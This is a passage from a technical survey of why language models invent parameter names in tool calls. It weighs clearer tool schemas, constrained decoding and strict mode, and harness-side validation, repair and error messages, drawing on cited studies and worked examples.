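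Other surveys found better definitions. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random, of which 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, and none of the schemas had a fatal error such as an invalid type or a malformed list of properties. All but seven of the tools had a description, a far better rate than Shi and colleagues found, perhaps because Afsar looked at JavaScript packages instead of Python ones and could count only servers that ran. The schemas could still be inaccurate, since one that lists `q` when the code requires `query` would pass the same check.

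*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) graded the text in 1,856 tool definitions. It found that 77% of parameter descriptions included practical constraints, such as what input the tool requires, compared with 28% of tool descriptions. Vague parameter descriptions therefore do not seem to be the norm.

Repair records suggest that when a tool definition causes trouble, the fault is more often in the schema than in the wording. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) sorted fixes to MCP software by type and found 15 that corrected the declared structure of a tool's input, but only one that added missing guidance to a description. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counted 16 issues in which a developer had declared or registered a tool incorrectly, including faults in its parameter definitions.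 Both counts probably overrepresent errors that stop a tool from working, because developers are more likely to notice those than a vague sentence.

### Definitions that fall behind

A correct definition can also become outdated. *HarnessAPI* (2026) cites a study which found that 88.6% of MCP servers are wrappers around an existing web service. Their developers have two interfaces to maintain, and a change to the service can make the wrapper's tool definitions wrong until someone updates them.

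Such changes do happen. The payments company Stripe renamed a parameter for settlement timing in 2025, according to *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026). *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) found that most replacements for outdated functions kept the same parameters. Among 139 replacements with a single type of parameter change, 21 renamed a parameter and 31 removed one.

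Nobody can look up how often MCP tool parameters are renamed, because the official registry doesn't store tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found none in the registry's 72,606 version records, which cover 21,643 servers.

The definition can even change between the moment the model reads it and the moment the server receives the call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes how ordinary routing, or a rollback to an earlier version, can deliver a call to a different release of the server. One of its examples is the Azure MCP Server, where a beta release introduced a parameter called `public-network-access` that the previous release lacked. If a model read the newer definition and set this parameter, and the call then reached the older release, the server would receive an undeclared name that the model had copied correctly. In the server's log, this would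 look like any other invented parameter. (Updates that widen what a tool may do are a separate problem, of security.)

### Do models read parameter names?

Better definitions can help only if models use what is in them. Li and colleagues tested whether models do so when choosing a tool. They offered a model two email tools that were identical apart from one parameter name (and a random two-letter label), asked it to send an email, and recorded which tool it called. They ran 200 trials per comparison on each of five models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. If the parameter name made no difference, the models would choose each tool about half the time.

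| Change to one of the two tools | How often models chose the changed tool |
|---|---|
| `to` becomes `recipient_id` | 1.0–10.0% |
| `to` becomes `receiver` | 35.2–51.0% |
| `body` becomes `text` | 45.5–54.6% |

The word "receiver" never appeared in the requests, so the models were not simply matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` sounds like an identifier, perhaps a number in an address book, while the requests gave email addresses.

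Field descriptions removed almost all of this effect. Without them, the models chose the tool with `to` over the one with `recipient_id` in 90–99% of trials. When both tools had the same description of the field, the figure fell to 50–60%. This is good evidence for the documentation view, since a short description made up for a misleading name.

This evidence is about how a model chooses a tool, though, not how it writes the call. A model that avoids a tool with a `recipient_id` parameter when it has an alternative may still copy the parameter name correctly when it has none.

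In a variation that comes closer to testing for invented parameters, Li and colleagues asked the models to copy the email to a second person, and only one of the tools had a `cc` parameter. When that tool used `to` for the recipient, all five models chose it every time. When it used `recipient_id`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek chose it in only 53–67% of trials and otherwise called the tool that lacked `cc`. The experiment counted these calls whether or not their arguments were valid, and the paper does not report whether the models dropped the copy or sent a `cc` that the tool didn't have. Checking those calls for undeclared parameters would be an easy next step.

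### Corrupting the documentation

If poor definitions cause invented names, worse definitions should produce more invented names. Xiong and colleagues tested this by making the definitions worse for GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the comparison between conditions is still useful.

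For each model, the researchers collected 600 runs as a record of correct behaviour. They then repeated every run under 15 corruptions, which made 9,000 corrupted runs per model. Six corruptions altered the tool definition, four the user's request, and five the data that tools returned. An automatic check compared the parameters in each new run with those in the original.

The table gives the results for the six corruptions of the definition, as a range across the four models.

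| Change to the definition | Runs with an invented name | Runs with a value that broke the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Remove descriptions of required parameters | 0.17–3.00% | 0.83–2.17% |
| Remove usage examples | 0–1.83% | 1.67–3.50% |
| Substitute descriptions from unrelated tools | 0.17–2.17% | 2.00–4.50% |
| Swap the descriptions of two parameters | 0–3.67% | 0.50–3.00% |
| Change the order of the parameters | 0–2.83% | 0.67–2.83% |
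| State the wrong types | 0–2.17% | 20.50–24.00% |

The corruptions strongly affected other errors. Stating the wrong types led to many values that broke the specification, and removing a detail from the user's request produced values that departed from the task in 42–59% of runs. But invented names stayed between 0 and 3.67% under all 15 corruptions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the cause lies in the models' training, and that better inputs won't be enough without fine-tuning.

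That conclusion goes further than the experiment. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the corruptions of the definition change descriptions, examples and types, or move parameters around, but none renames a parameter. Two other corruptions change the naming style of keys and one replaces the keys altogether, but only in the data that tools return. The experiment therefore shows that these models could usually copy a name even when the text around it was missing or wrong. It did not test whether a strange or misleading name would cause more errors.

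The experiment also used runs that a model had already completed correctly, so it tended to leave out tools whose definitions were bad enough to produce an invented name from the start.

Qwen2.5-Plus, which made the error most often, made it slightly more often when the tool definition was corrupted. The published percentages work out to 94 invented names in 3,600 runs with a corrupted definition (2.6%) and 89 in 5,400 runs with other corruptions (1.6%). The difference is small, but it is in the direction that the documentation view predicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed almost no difference (1.0% and 0.8%), and the other two models made the error too rarely for a useful comparison.

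### Changing the names themselves

Two later papers made the change that Xiong and colleagues left out. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) first measured which parameter names a model expects. They gave six models a request and the name of a tool without its schema, and had each model write the call ten times. If the model used the same parameter names each time, it had a strong expectation.

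They then compared two versions of each tool, one whose schema matched what the model expected and one with changed parameter names or types. Errors stayed rare when the schema matched, however strong the expectation was. When the schema clashed, the rate of invented names rose with the strength of the expectation, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.64. Wrong values followed the same pattern only weakly (0.30 to 0.38).

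Qi and colleagues also tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on about 1,000 benchmark tasks with renamed parameters. In one version, they changed the tool's name and description too. Across these tests, 24–28% of the calls to the right tool had a wrong parameter name or value.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In 300 dialogues, renaming and reordering the parameters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 0.767 to 0.760, a difference of two dialogues. Adding outdated examples that used the old names lowered accuracy by four dialogues. Adding a similar but irrelevant tool had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.047.

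Both papers tested Qwen3.5-9B, so the difference must come from the tasks, the new names or the scoring. The names seem likely to matter. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a "mild" setting meant to resemble routine maintenance, whereas Qi and colleagues found the most errors where the model had a strong prior for a different name. But conflict with a prior cannot be the whole explanation, because neutral names such as `arg_01` also conflict with any prior, and they lowered performance by only about two points in Tajdini and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps a plausible alternative is easier to confuse with the usual name than an obvious placeholder is, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

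Qi and colleagues' results make it hard to treat the tool definition and the model's training as rival causes. An expectation learned in training causes few errors until a schema departs from it, and the departure causes the most errors when the expectation is strong. This is also why Lee and colleagues could hope to reduce errors by renaming tools to match what the model expects.

There is also evidence that models can invent names even when the definition contains everything they need. Qi and colleagues' method, EscapeGuard, leaves the definition unchanged and strengthens the model's attention to the schema when it detects a clash. Among calls to the right tool, the rate of invented names fell from 8.7% to 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 2.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. The right names were already in the prompt, so better documentation was not the only way to prevent these errors.

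### What a better definition can do

Some improvements to a tool definition take little work. A developer can describe each field, list the keys inside nested objects, and delete old names from descriptions and examples. Generating the definition from the code that runs the tool, as HarnessAPI does, keeps it consistent with the code when the code changes.

These measures should work best against substituted names, where the model uses the wrong name for a parameter that exists. A clearer description of `from` might well stop a model from sending `date` instead. Added parameters, such as `requireUnique` in the Pi case, are harder to prevent this way. A developer could add a sentence forbidding extra keys, but no description can list every parameter that a model might make up.

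A change to MCP in July 2026 gave developers more ways to state rules in the schema itself by letting tool schemas use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema 2020-12, a newer version of the notation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Improving Tool-Call Reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* illustrates this with a bank-transfer tool. In the old version, the rule that transfers above $10,000 need an approval code appears only in a description, so a call without the code passes validation. The new version uses `if` and `then` to make the code a required parameter above that amount. It also uses `oneOf` to separate internal transfers from wire transfers, so a call cannot mix their parameters.

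The most useful addition for rejecting invented names is `unevaluatedProperties`. The older `additionalProperties` recognises only the names listed in the same part of the schema. If a developer has split the parameters between two alternatives, setting it to `false` at the top would reject legitimate names along with invented ones. Setting `unevaluatedProperties` to `false` accepts the names in whichever alternative matches the call and rejects the rest, so the developer doesn't have to leave the schema open to invented names.

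The new keywords do not by themselves stop a model from writing an undeclared name. In the bank example, the server checks the arguments after the model has written them and returns an error that the model can use to repair the call. A stricter schema may therefore increase the number of logged errors, because the server now rejects calls it used to accept.

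## The view that output should be constrained to the schema

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model is writing a call, so it can prevent an invented name instead of rejecting it afterwards. A language model writes a call one token, or short piece of text, at a time. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one. If a tool has no parameter called `requireUnique`, that software can block the tokens that would spell it.

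The main argument for constraining output to the schema is that it works whatever the cause of the error. A training habit, a vague definition or a long context can produce an invented name only by making it probable, and a blocked token cannot appear however probable it is. Retraining and better documentation reduce these errors but don't eliminate them, and even a low error rate is a nuisance at scale. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a batch job that processes 400,000 documents overnight. If 0.3% of them fail, somebody has to sort out 1,200 failures.

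### How the software blocks a name

Before the model writes anything, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules describing every text that the schema permits. A simplified grammar for `get_autocomplete`, the search-suggestion tool, needs only three rules:

```
call   = "{" q [ "," region ] "}"
q      = '"q"' ":" string
region = '"region"' ":" string
```

The square brackets mark an optional part. No rule contains `query` or `limit`, so text that follows the grammar cannot use them as parameter names. The grammar also fixes the order of the parameters, as the commercial versions do. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, required parameters come before optional ones, while OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes keeping the schema's order.

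The software then repeats the same steps for every token:

1. It keeps track of the current position in the grammar, such as "just after the value of `q`".
2. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token.
3. The software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, scaling them up so that they add to 1 again.
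5. It samples a token from these new probabilities and moves to the next position.

If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of tokens that the grammar allows, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \ \text{ for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Tokens do not correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. One token might contain both a closing quote and a comma, and the software can allow it only if the grammar permits every character. Inside a string value, the grammar permits nearly any text. When a model writes the replacement text for a file edit, the grammar forces it to escape quotation marks correctly but places almost no other limits on the text.

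Keeping track of the position is simple for a flat list of parameters, but harder when objects can contain other objects of the same kind to any depth. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of positions, so it cannot in general match brackets nested that way. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* gives this limitation as a reason for using a context-free grammar, which can describe recursive structures such as a page element that contains other page elements.

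### Two worked examples

The probabilities in these examples are invented for illustration. In the first example, a model is using Pi's edit tool and has just finished writing the value of `newText`, the last field that an edit may contain. It can close the object with a brace or write a comma and start another field.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `}` | 0.78 | 1 |
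| `,` | 0.22 | 0 |

Without masking, the model writes the comma about one time in five and then has to invent a key, because no legal key is left. Masking allows only the brace, which completes the edit. The mask removes only the invented key, which is consistent with strict mode ending the Pi failures in Ronacher's runs.

In the second example, a model is calling `get_autocomplete` and has just written the opening quote of the first parameter name. To show the renormalisation, we assume that the grammar allows the two parameters in either order and that each name is a single token.

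| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | 0.55 | 0 |
| `q` | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| `search` | 0.05 | 0 |
| `region` | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The allowed names have a total probability of 0.40, so `q` rises to 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. The model will most likely go on to write "Bonds" as the value, just as it would have done after `query`. Here the mask does something that deleting unknown keys cannot do, because it repairs a substituted name and keeps the search text. (If the tokenizer splits `query` into `q` and `uery`, the software allows the first piece and blocks the second.)

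How reliably masking repairs a call depends on how strongly the model favors the right name over the other valid ones. Kellermann's chatbot sent `date` where the tool expected `from`. Suppose the tool also had a parameter called `to`, and the model gave `date` a probability of 0.95, `from` 0.03 and `to` 0.02. Masking `date` would then produce `to` in 40% of calls, and the server would accept the date under the wrong parameter.

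### Strict mode in current products

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer strict mode, which developers turn on by setting `strict` to true for a tool. Anthropic's version is newer. *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced it as a public beta for two models, and it is now available for Anthropic's current models. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the setting guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the tool name is real, which rules out both invented parameters and invented tools. The example given there is a version of `get_weather` that sets `additionalProperties` to false, so a model using it could not send `units` in place of `unit`.

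Both companies support only part of JSON Schema, and they reject a request whose schema goes beyond it. Their limits differ a good deal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended keys | Refused | Refused |
| Optional parameters | Refused, but a required parameter may accept `null` | Up to 24 per request |
| Recursive schemas | Supported | Refused |
| Minimum and maximum values | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Refused |
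| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, 16 parameters with several possible types |

Anthropic limits schemas because of the computation needed to compile the grammar. It says each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. With 24 independent yes-or-no choices, there are about 16.8 million combinations. A request within every published limit can still fail as too complex, and compilation stops after 180 seconds. A developer cannot get around the limit on optional parameters by copying OpenAI's approach, because a parameter that accepts either a string or `null` counts towards the limit of 16.

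Compilation also delays the first request with a new schema. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure or the set of tools requires recompiling, but changing only tool names or descriptions does not. OpenAI's instructions are inconsistent about whether the delay affects all models or only fine-tuned ones.

The guarantee has some exceptions. With both companies, a safety refusal may not match the schema, and a response that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of a call. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so a strict call can contain "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema lists "Conversation topic 3". This exception does not apply to parameter names. OpenAI says that when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, strict mode is disabled for those calls.

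Developers who run open models have similar options. According to its *Tool Calling* documentation, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, constrains the arguments whenever the developer forces the model to call a tool. When calling a tool is optional, as is usual for agents, vLLM applies the constraint only if at least one tool has `strict` set to true. An earlier release did not offer the constraint in that case.

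Letting the model decide whether to call a tool is technically harder because its output can mix ordinary prose with tool calls, and the grammar must apply only to the calls. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes structural tags, which specify where free text may appear and where the output must follow a schema. Ronacher describes a related mechanism in the format of OpenAI's open models, where the model writes a marker to indicate that JSON will follow. The serving software can switch the grammar on when that marker appears.

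CodeReport Global's *vLLM Tool Calls Wrong?* (2026) relays a deployment report in which schema accuracy rose from 92% to 100% after the operators enabled constrained decoding for newer Kimi and DeepSeek models. A working mask should produce 100% by construction, so the 8% failure rate beforehand is more informative. That rate covers every kind of schema violation, and it comes second-hand from a single deployment.

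### Why some harnesses leave it off

Sometimes nobody has turned the constraint on. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface leaves strict mode off by default, although the company recommends using it. Its newer Responses interface tries to convert each schema to strict form. If it cannot, it falls back to unconstrained calling and records `strict: false` in the response, so a developer who does not check that value could believe the constraint was active. mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling* describes a program for serving open models in which built-in tools are strict by default but user-supplied tools are not.

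Ronacher says that Claude Code also leaves strict mode off, and guesses that the complexity limits are the reason. This is plausible for an agent with many tools. Four tools with six optional parameters each would use up the allowance of 24, and a user who connects a few MCP servers could easily pass 20 tools. Anthropic advises developers in this position to make only the critical tools strict, which leaves the others open to invented names.

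A harness also has little control over schemas that other people wrote. The GitHub tools that take a `params_dict` with any keys cannot use strict mode without a rewrite, because both companies disallow open-ended objects in it. The bank-transfer schema in the Agentic AI Foundation's example uses `if`, `then` and `oneOf`, none of which appear in Anthropic's list of supported features. So a developer who adopts the newer keywords to describe a tool more exactly may have to give up strict mode for that tool.

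OpenAI's treatment of optional parameters causes its own problems, as a developer complains in the forum thread *Strict=True and Required Fields!*. In strict mode, the model must send every parameter, using `null` for those it would have left out. A server that accepts a call without `region` may reject one where `region` is `null`, so the harness has to remove the nulls first.

The delay matters most to agents that load tools as they need them, since each new set of tools can require a new grammar. Compiling schemas may also create a privacy risk. Anthropic caches compiled schemas separately from conversations and warns customers not to put protected health information into parameter names or enum values, so a hospital could not use an enum of its patients' names to stop a model from inventing one.

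### Effects on the quality of the answer

Masking guarantees a legal call, but it can change which legal call the model makes. Suppose a user asks `get_autocomplete` for five suggestions for "Bonds" and does not mention a country. After writing the search text, the model closes the object with probability 0.40 and writes a comma with probability 0.60. After the comma, it would continue with `limit` 95% of the time and `region` 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

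The software has to allow the comma because `region` could legally follow it. Once the model has written the comma, the mask blocks `limit` and leaves only `region`. As a result, 60% of the calls include a country that the user never mentioned. If the software had instead let the model write whole calls freely and thrown away the illegal ones, only about 7% of the remaining calls (0.03 out of 0.43) would have included `region`. The software applies the mask one token at a time and doesn't correct for the fact that the comma was probable only because of `limit`.

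Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Their method samples repeatedly and uses the samples to estimate how likely each partial text is to lead to a legal output. This brings the results closer to the model's own distribution over legal outputs, but the repeated sampling makes the method slower than an ordinary mask. For tool calls, OpenAI's rule that every parameter is required may be a simpler fix. The model must then write `region` in every call but can set it to `null`, so the comma no longer forces it to name a country.

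Researchers disagree about whether constraints lower the quality of answers in practice, and most of the experiments concern reasoning tasks instead of tool calls. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. On some classification tasks, though, these formats helped. Part of the damage came from the order of the fields. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote its answer before its reasons, so it never worked the problem out first.

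Will Kurt (2024) replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison had used poor prompts for structured output. He reran three of the reasoning tasks on a small Llama model with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on all three. Kurt works for the company behind Outlines, a constrained-decoding library, so he has an interest in the result, but his criticism of the prompts does not depend on it.

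*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) partly reconciles the two results. It argues that a grammar that permits only the final answer leaves the model no room to reason, and that adding that room to the grammar avoids the loss. Its method lets the model write freely and constrains only the parts that need it. On symbolic reasoning benchmarks, the method scored up to 10 percentage points above the baselines, which included fully unconstrained output.

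Tool calling already works much like this in current products. A reasoning model can think in free text before it calls a tool, and the grammar covers only the call. The losses Tam and colleagues measured are therefore a weak guide to how strict mode affects an agent. They are more relevant to a tool whose parameters include the model's analysis, especially if the schema puts the conclusion before the reasoning.

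Direct evidence on tool calls is thinner. Anthropic, which sells structured outputs, advertises them as having no impact on model performance. In a forum post titled *Bug Report*, however, a user found that GPT-5.1 failed to fill in search filters in strict mode. For example, it left out the brand when asked for "colors for NorthPeak". The user wanted the option of free-form keys. A handful of failed queries from one application cannot show that the constraint caused the failures, since the model might have missed the brand without it.

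The providers' advice suggests that a grammar works best when the model is already likely to follow it. The vLLM project promises a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one", and recommends also describing the expected format in the prompt. OpenAI warns that a model under a complicated custom grammar can drift into long or repetitive text that is syntactically valid but wrong in meaning. It suggests tightening the grammar, improving the tool description or allowing more reasoning. Developers who use strict mode therefore still have a reason to choose clear parameter names.

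Ronacher used to be more sceptical of constrained tool calls because of these trade-offs. He still thinks the trade-offs can exist in general, but the Pi case moved him considerably towards favouring stronger guarantees. Constraining the output looks worthwhile in that case because the edits were already correct and the mask only had to close the object.

### Wrong values in legal calls

A grammar that permits any string as a value cannot stop a model from making one up. Chethan's industrial study *The Semantic Training Gap*, in which a model invented the station "BOND-1", also tested the effect of giving the model a list of permitted values. The study's 72 calls covered six simulated operations, including an aerospace plant, a drug factory and a warehouse. Each operation had twelve tools, with one question per tool. The model then answered the same questions again with restricted parameters.

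With free-text parameters, the model fabricated 31 identifiers (43%), at rates ranging from 33% in the warehouse to 50% in the drug factory and the food plant. In the restricted condition, an enum listed the identifiers that existed, such as S1 to S6, along with what each one meant. The model fabricated none, and Chethan counted all 72 results as correct.

The paper is clearer about how many identifiers were invented than about the damage they did. According to the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, as "BOND-1" did, and the other four caused database errors. The results table, however, lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31.

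The enum both limited the possible values and showed the model what they were. The questions used ordinary phrases like "the bonding station". A model that sees only `station_id: string` has little chance of working out that this means S4, so the 43% partly measures missing information. Chethan acknowledges that the design does not separate the enum from the added context, although he expects an enum alone would remove most of the fabrications. The study also did not test constrained decoding separately, so it cannot show how much masking would help a model that already has a good list.

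Masking with a bare list could even make such an error harder to find. If the schema permitted S1 to S6 without explaining them, a model that would otherwise write "BOND-1" would have to output one of the six. If it output S1, which is a milling machine in the aerospace plant, the query would return real data about the wrong station, which looks more convincing than an empty result.

Enums also work only for values that a developer can list in advance, and nobody can list every search query or file edit. Most of the simulated operations had six stations, and the largest had 14. A real factory may have thousands of pieces of equipment, but OpenAI allows only 1,000 enum values in a schema. A permitted value can still be false, such as when a model sets a parameter to say that the user has approved a payment when they haven't.

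### Losing sight of what the model tried to do

An invented parameter name is sometimes useful information. Suppose a user asks Pi to replace a word regardless of capitalisation, and the model adds `matchCase: false` to the edit. Pi rejects the call because it has no such option, and both the model and anyone reading the log can see why. In strict mode the model cannot write that key, so it sends the edit without it. Pi then replaces only the exact text and leaves other capitalisations unchanged, without reporting an error.

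How much a developer loses this way depends on how often invented names reflect a real need. In the Pi case, they mostly seem not to, since keys such as `cost` and `children` have no obvious use in a file edit. A substituted name usually reflects a need, but the correct parameter can often meet it.

Developers can give the model another way to express what the schema leaves out. OpenAI says it did this for refusals, by adding a separate field that a program can detect when the model refuses an unsafe request. A tool could also have a declared parameter for instructions it cannot carry out, although a model might fill it in needlessly. If the harness lets the model choose whether to call a tool, the model can also explain the problem in words.

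Anyone who runs their own serving software could block the name and still keep the information by logging the blocked tokens and their probabilities. In the example with the brace and the comma, the log would record that the mask removed 22% of the probability. It would also show where a model repeatedly gives probability to a parameter that the tool doesn't have. Customers of a closed service would need the provider to supply such a log. Without one, they can see the invented names only by leaving the constraint off and checking each finished call.

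## The view that the surrounding software should handle invented parameters

The harness receives each call before the tool runs, so it can deal with invented parameter names first. People who favour this approach expect models to keep making some formatting mistakes, and they want the harness to handle them with little effort. In the Pi case, a few lines of code could have removed the stray key and avoided another call to the model.

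The harness is also the part a developer controls. Someone who writes a coding agent cannot retrain Claude or rewrite the tool definitions of every MCP server a user connects, and strict mode does not support some schemas. A check on the finished call works with any model and any schema. It also preserves the invented name, which the harness can use as a clue to what the call was meant to do. Constrained decoding would have blocked that name.

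The developer trungutt (2026), in *feat(tools): generic input-shape repair for tool calls (validate-then-repair)*, argues that Docker's agent software should repair malformed tool inputs. A model that sends one file path where the tool expects a list gets an unreadable error, wastes a turn and usually repeats the mistake. In trungutt's view, open models get a poor reputation for mistakes that a better harness would have fixed.

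### Three policies, two calls

When a call includes an undeclared parameter, the harness can reject the call and explain why, repair the call, or ignore the parameter and run the rest. The table applies each policy to two faulty calls to `get_autocomplete`, the search-suggestion tool. One call uses `query` instead of the required `q`, and the other is correct except for an extra `limit`.

| Policy | `{"query": "Bonds", "region": "AU"}` | `{"q": "Bonds", "region": "AU", "limit": 5}` |
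|---|---|---|
| Reject and explain | The model receives an error and has to send the call again | The same, although the call would have worked without `limit` |
| Repair | An alias turns `query` into `q`, and the search runs | The harness removes `limit`, and the search runs |
| Ignore unknown keys | The harness drops `query`, and the call fails because `q` is missing | The search runs and returns the usual number of suggestions |

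If the software ignores unknown keys, the second call works but the first still fails. The failure is visible because `q` is required. If `q` were optional, like `unit` in the weather example, the call would fail silently.

Repair handles both calls, but only if someone has already written the alias. That works for a name that models use repeatedly, but not for the keys in the Pi case, which keep changing.

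An alias can also map an invented parameter to the wrong real one. If a tool has both `from` and `to`, the right translation of `date` depends on whether the user meant a start date or an end date. The harness usually doesn't have that information. Rejecting the call leaves the choice to the model, which is better informed because it has the conversation in its context.

Rejecting the call also lets the model try again safely, because the tool has not run yet. After a failure inside the tool, a second attempt could duplicate a payment or a message.

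### When the dropped key was an instruction

The following example is an illustration, not a reported incident. A user asks an agent to clear out old log files but wants to see the list before anything goes. The agent has a tool, `delete_files`, whose only parameter is `pattern`. Many command-line programs have a "dry run" option that lists the changes without making them, so the model sends:

```json
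{"pattern": "logs/*.txt", "dry_run": true}
```

Suppose a model passes `dry_run` to a file-deletion tool that has no such option. If the harness ignores unknown keys, it drops `dry_run`, and the tool deletes every matching file. If the harness rejects the call instead, the model loses a turn but can then list the files some other way.

Unlike dropping `dry_run`, dropping `notes` or `cost`, two of the keys that Ronacher saw in the Pi failures, does no harm, because neither would have changed what the tool was supposed to do. But a validator can't distinguish these calls, since each has every required parameter and one name that the schema doesn't list.

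A sensible rule would depend on what the tool can do, because ignoring unknown keys is much less risky for a search tool than for one that deletes files or sends money.

Even read-only tools can return misleading results, however. PAIML's *Input Validation and Output Schemas*, a guide to building MCP servers, describes a sales query whose `date_range` is "last month" when the server needs a start and an end date. A server that ignores the range returns every order it has, and the model could report the total as last month's sales. This example involves a bad value, but ignoring an invented parameter name would have the same effect.

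### What existing harnesses do

Claude Code uses different policies for different faults. It repairs some and ignores others, through the type conversions, aliases and key filtering already described. Ronacher found that it also checks the model's visible text for stray tool-call markup. When it finds some, it records the event and asks the model to try again.

Pi rejects calls that contain invented parameters. *How to Build a Harness*, an online tutorial, reproduces Pi's validation code. The error message lists each fault and its position in the call, followed by a full copy of the arguments. Pi uses the AJV validator, whose standard message for an invented parameter is "must NOT have additional properties". The error gives the position of the object containing the invented parameter but not the parameter's name, which the model has to find in the copy.

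Pi does make one repair before it validates arguments. Its edit tool used to take a single `oldText` and `newText` and now takes a list of edits. According to *Runtime Overhaul*, a history of the project, a feature added in spring 2026 lets a tool rewrite its arguments before validation, and the edit tool uses this to convert the old form when someone resumes an old session. Pi's developers knew the old form because they had designed it, but they did not design `requireUnique`.

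Docker merged trungutt's change in May 2026 and later moved the code into a library, which Docker's *aijson* (2026) documents. The library first tries to parse the arguments unchanged. If that fails, it tries four repairs, such as turning a single path into a one-item list, and then parses again. If the call still doesn't parse, the model receives the original error.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose a model calls a tool to write the text `[1,2,3]` to a file. Software that "fixed" anything resembling a list before checking the schema would corrupt the file. Docker's version leaves the text alone because the tool expects a string there and the first parse succeeds.

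None of the four repairs deals with an invented name. Go, the language Docker uses, ignores unknown keys by default when it parses JSON and leaves missing fields empty. An extra `limit` would disappear without triggering a repair. A call with `query` instead of `q` would also parse, but the tool would search for an empty string unless its code checked for one.

Smaller projects have explicitly chosen how to handle invented parameters. The documentation of *validate_tool_args*, a function in a Rust library, permits unknown fields because "LLMs often include them and tools should be lenient on input". Another Rust project's *tool_validation.rs* rejects them and names each one in the error. An MCP gateway's *schema validator* converts types where that is safe and lists the valid parameters when it rejects a call.

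### Getting the error to the model

Rejecting a call helps only if the model receives the reason. MCP has two kinds of error, protocol errors and tool execution errors. In 2025, harnesses caught protocol errors themselves and passed only tool execution errors on to the model, so if a server reported a bad argument as a protocol error, the model did not receive the reason. fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed classing all bad-argument errors as tool execution errors, and the November 2025 specification does so.

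Servers can still report errors incorrectly. The Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a guide for Python developers, warns against returning an error message as ordinary text. The result then has no error flag, so the model may mistake the message for the tool's answer.

### What the message must contain

Ray and Goyal tested the effect of error messages' content most directly. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), two models each planned a series of commands for each of 50 small text-adventure games. A program checked each plan and reported the first invalid command, and the model had four attempts in all. The table shows how many games each model won with each kind of feedback.

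| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error ("Command 1 is not admissible") | 14 | 8 |
| Position and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| Position, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information as JSON, with an error label | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid alternatives, and its format made little difference. In a subset of 15 games, models that received the original error won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

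The harness can always list the valid alternatives to an invented parameter, because they are the names in the schema. A good message for the first call in the table would be "`get_autocomplete` has no parameter `query`. It accepts `q` (required) and `region`." The benefit may be smaller than in the games, though, because the tool definition already gives the model those names, whereas the players had no such list. Pi's message is somewhat incomplete by this standard, since it gives the position and the rejected arguments but not the alternatives.

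A good message also doesn't always defeat a habit, as Gu and colleagues found with the agents that kept writing `click`.

### How well models correct themselves

Where an error message is placed can matter as much as its wording. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models three kinds of tool error and recorded what the models did next. One kind was fixable, meaning the error named something to change. Their software puts the standard error message about additional properties in this group.

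Five of the six models in the first study corrected between 2% and 80% of fixable errors when the error was reported in the tool's result, as it is in most harnesses. They almost always took the right action when a note in the user's message described the failure instead.

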